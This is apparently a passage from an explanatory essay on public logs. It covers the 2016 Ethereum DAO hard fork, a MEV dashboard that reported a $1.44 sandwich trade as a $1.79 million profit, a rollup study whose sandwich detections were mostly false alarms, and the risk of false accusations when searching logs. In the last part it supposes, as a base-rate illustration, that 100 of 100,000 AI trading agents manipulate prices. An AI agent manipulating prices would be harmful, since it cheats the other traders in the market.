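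Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) said that neither the foundation nor anyone else could decide alone whether to fork. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87% of ether holders in an informal poll supported a reversal. On 20 July 2016, new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract that paid it back to the fund's investors. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners had switched to the new version.

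*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) calls the reversal an "irregular state change" and notes that Ethereum's rules stayed the same. The software changed who owned the money from that block onwards, without the signatures a transfer normally needs. A blockchain is therefore immutable only as long as enough of its users want it to be.

The reversal permanently split Ethereum. Supporters of Ethereum Classic, the unreversed version, declared that the blockchain "represents absolute truth", and the thief kept the stolen coins on that version. By September 2016, Ethereum Classic was worth $119 million and the thief's share about $7 million, according to Fortune (2016). Critics complained that some influential supporters of the reversal had money in The DAO.

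After a split, both versions of the chain keep the same earlier records but add different new ones, so a dishonest bank could anchor a different root on each version and later show whichever suited it. The rules for a log should specify in advance which version counts. They shouldn't rely on another reversal, because Ethereum's users would not split the chain over a loan of 12,000 euros.

### How a $1.44 purchase became a $1.79 million loss

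In March 2026 EigenPhi, a public dashboard that tracks maximal extractable value (MEV), showed bots making $4.75 million from sandwich attacks on Ethereum over 30 days. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of the MEV research company Flashbots, found that three attacks accounted for about 99% of this total and that their real profit was close to zero.

In one case, someone spent $1.44 on an obscure token called NSWP and got almost nothing for it. The token's contract takes 90% of every transfer as a fee, which the dashboard didn't account for properly.

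| Step | What happened | What the dashboard showed |
|---|---|---|
| The bot buys | It pays 9.6481 ETH for 74,009 tokens but receives only about 7,400 | The bot has 74,009 tokens |
| The victim buys | They pay $1.44 and get a tiny fraction of a token | A victim of a sandwich attack |
| The bot sells | It sends 7,400 tokens, of which 740 reach the pool, and gets 9.6487 ETH | The bot still has about 66,600 tokens |
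| The profit | $1.22, minus $1.22 in transaction fees | $1.79 million |

The bot had actually sold nearly everything. The dashboard apparently divided the sale price of about $20,100 by the 740 tokens that reached the pool, giving about $27 per token. At that price, 66,600 nonexistent tokens would be worth about $1.8 million.

In another of the three attacks, a trade implied a price of about $5 billion for a single token. Correcting the figures for all three lowers the average profit per attack from about $76 to less than $1. The blockchain had recorded every transfer correctly, so tamper-evidence did not prevent this mistake.

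### False alarms where trades are private

Researchers can also see attacks where there are none. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied five rollups with private mempools. Rollups are networks, such as Base and Arbitrum, that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum.

Gogol and colleagues searched nine months of trades from 2025 for sandwich patterns within a single block. They found 54,527 and concluded that over 95% failed basic economic checks. For example, a real attacker normally sells the amount it has just bought, but the amounts bought and sold were within 10% of each other in only about 15% of cases.

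Most of the flagged bots were just very active. The typical one on Base made about 6,300 transactions a day but produced only 14 of these patterns in nine months. In less careful searches, two strangers can also look like one attacker because many people trade through the same software.

The study's profit estimates are less convincing. They come from a formula under which a bot loses money whenever it spends more than its victim. In the simple pool described earlier, a bot spent 40,000 USDC ahead of the fund's 20,000 and gained about 780, but the formula wrongly gives a loss of 400. The 95% may therefore be too high, and the finding that a typical pattern lost money is doubtful. The mismatched amounts don't depend on the formula, though, and Heimbach and colleagues, who used stricter rules, found far fewer attacks on Base.

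### Accusing someone from a public log

Honest behaviour is so much more common than misconduct that a search of a large log of AI decisions can produce mostly false accusations, even with a test that sounds accurate. Suppose a log covers 100,000 trading agents, of which 100 manipulate prices. If a test catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 2% of the honest agents, it would wrongly accuse 1,998 agents, and about 96% of its accusations would be false.

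Anyone who finds a suspicious pattern in a log should therefore investigate before making an accusation. They should find out who gained and who lost, using the amounts that changed hands, estimate how often the pattern would appear by chance, and ask the operator for an explanation before naming the operator. The bank could quickly explain the broker's 30 applications, and it could prevent the confusion by publishing a guide to what each entry counts.

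Supporters of public logs can reply that people caught these mistakes because the information was public. Anyone can look up the NSWP bot's balance and see that the tokens aren't there, or test the formula that Gogol and colleagues published. A regulator that misreads a private log may never hear from someone who could have spotted the error. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica that the credit agencies kept insisting she owed a $240,000 student loan, even after the loan's manager confirmed that she didn't. Outsiders couldn't check how the agencies had verified the debt.

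This is a good reason to publish the data behind any public accusation, but publishing it doesn't protect the accused from the first headline. Someone has to notice the mistake, and the correction has to reach the people who saw the accusation. A dashboard or research group that names a bank should therefore post any correction on the page where the accusation appeared and send it to everyone who downloaded the results.
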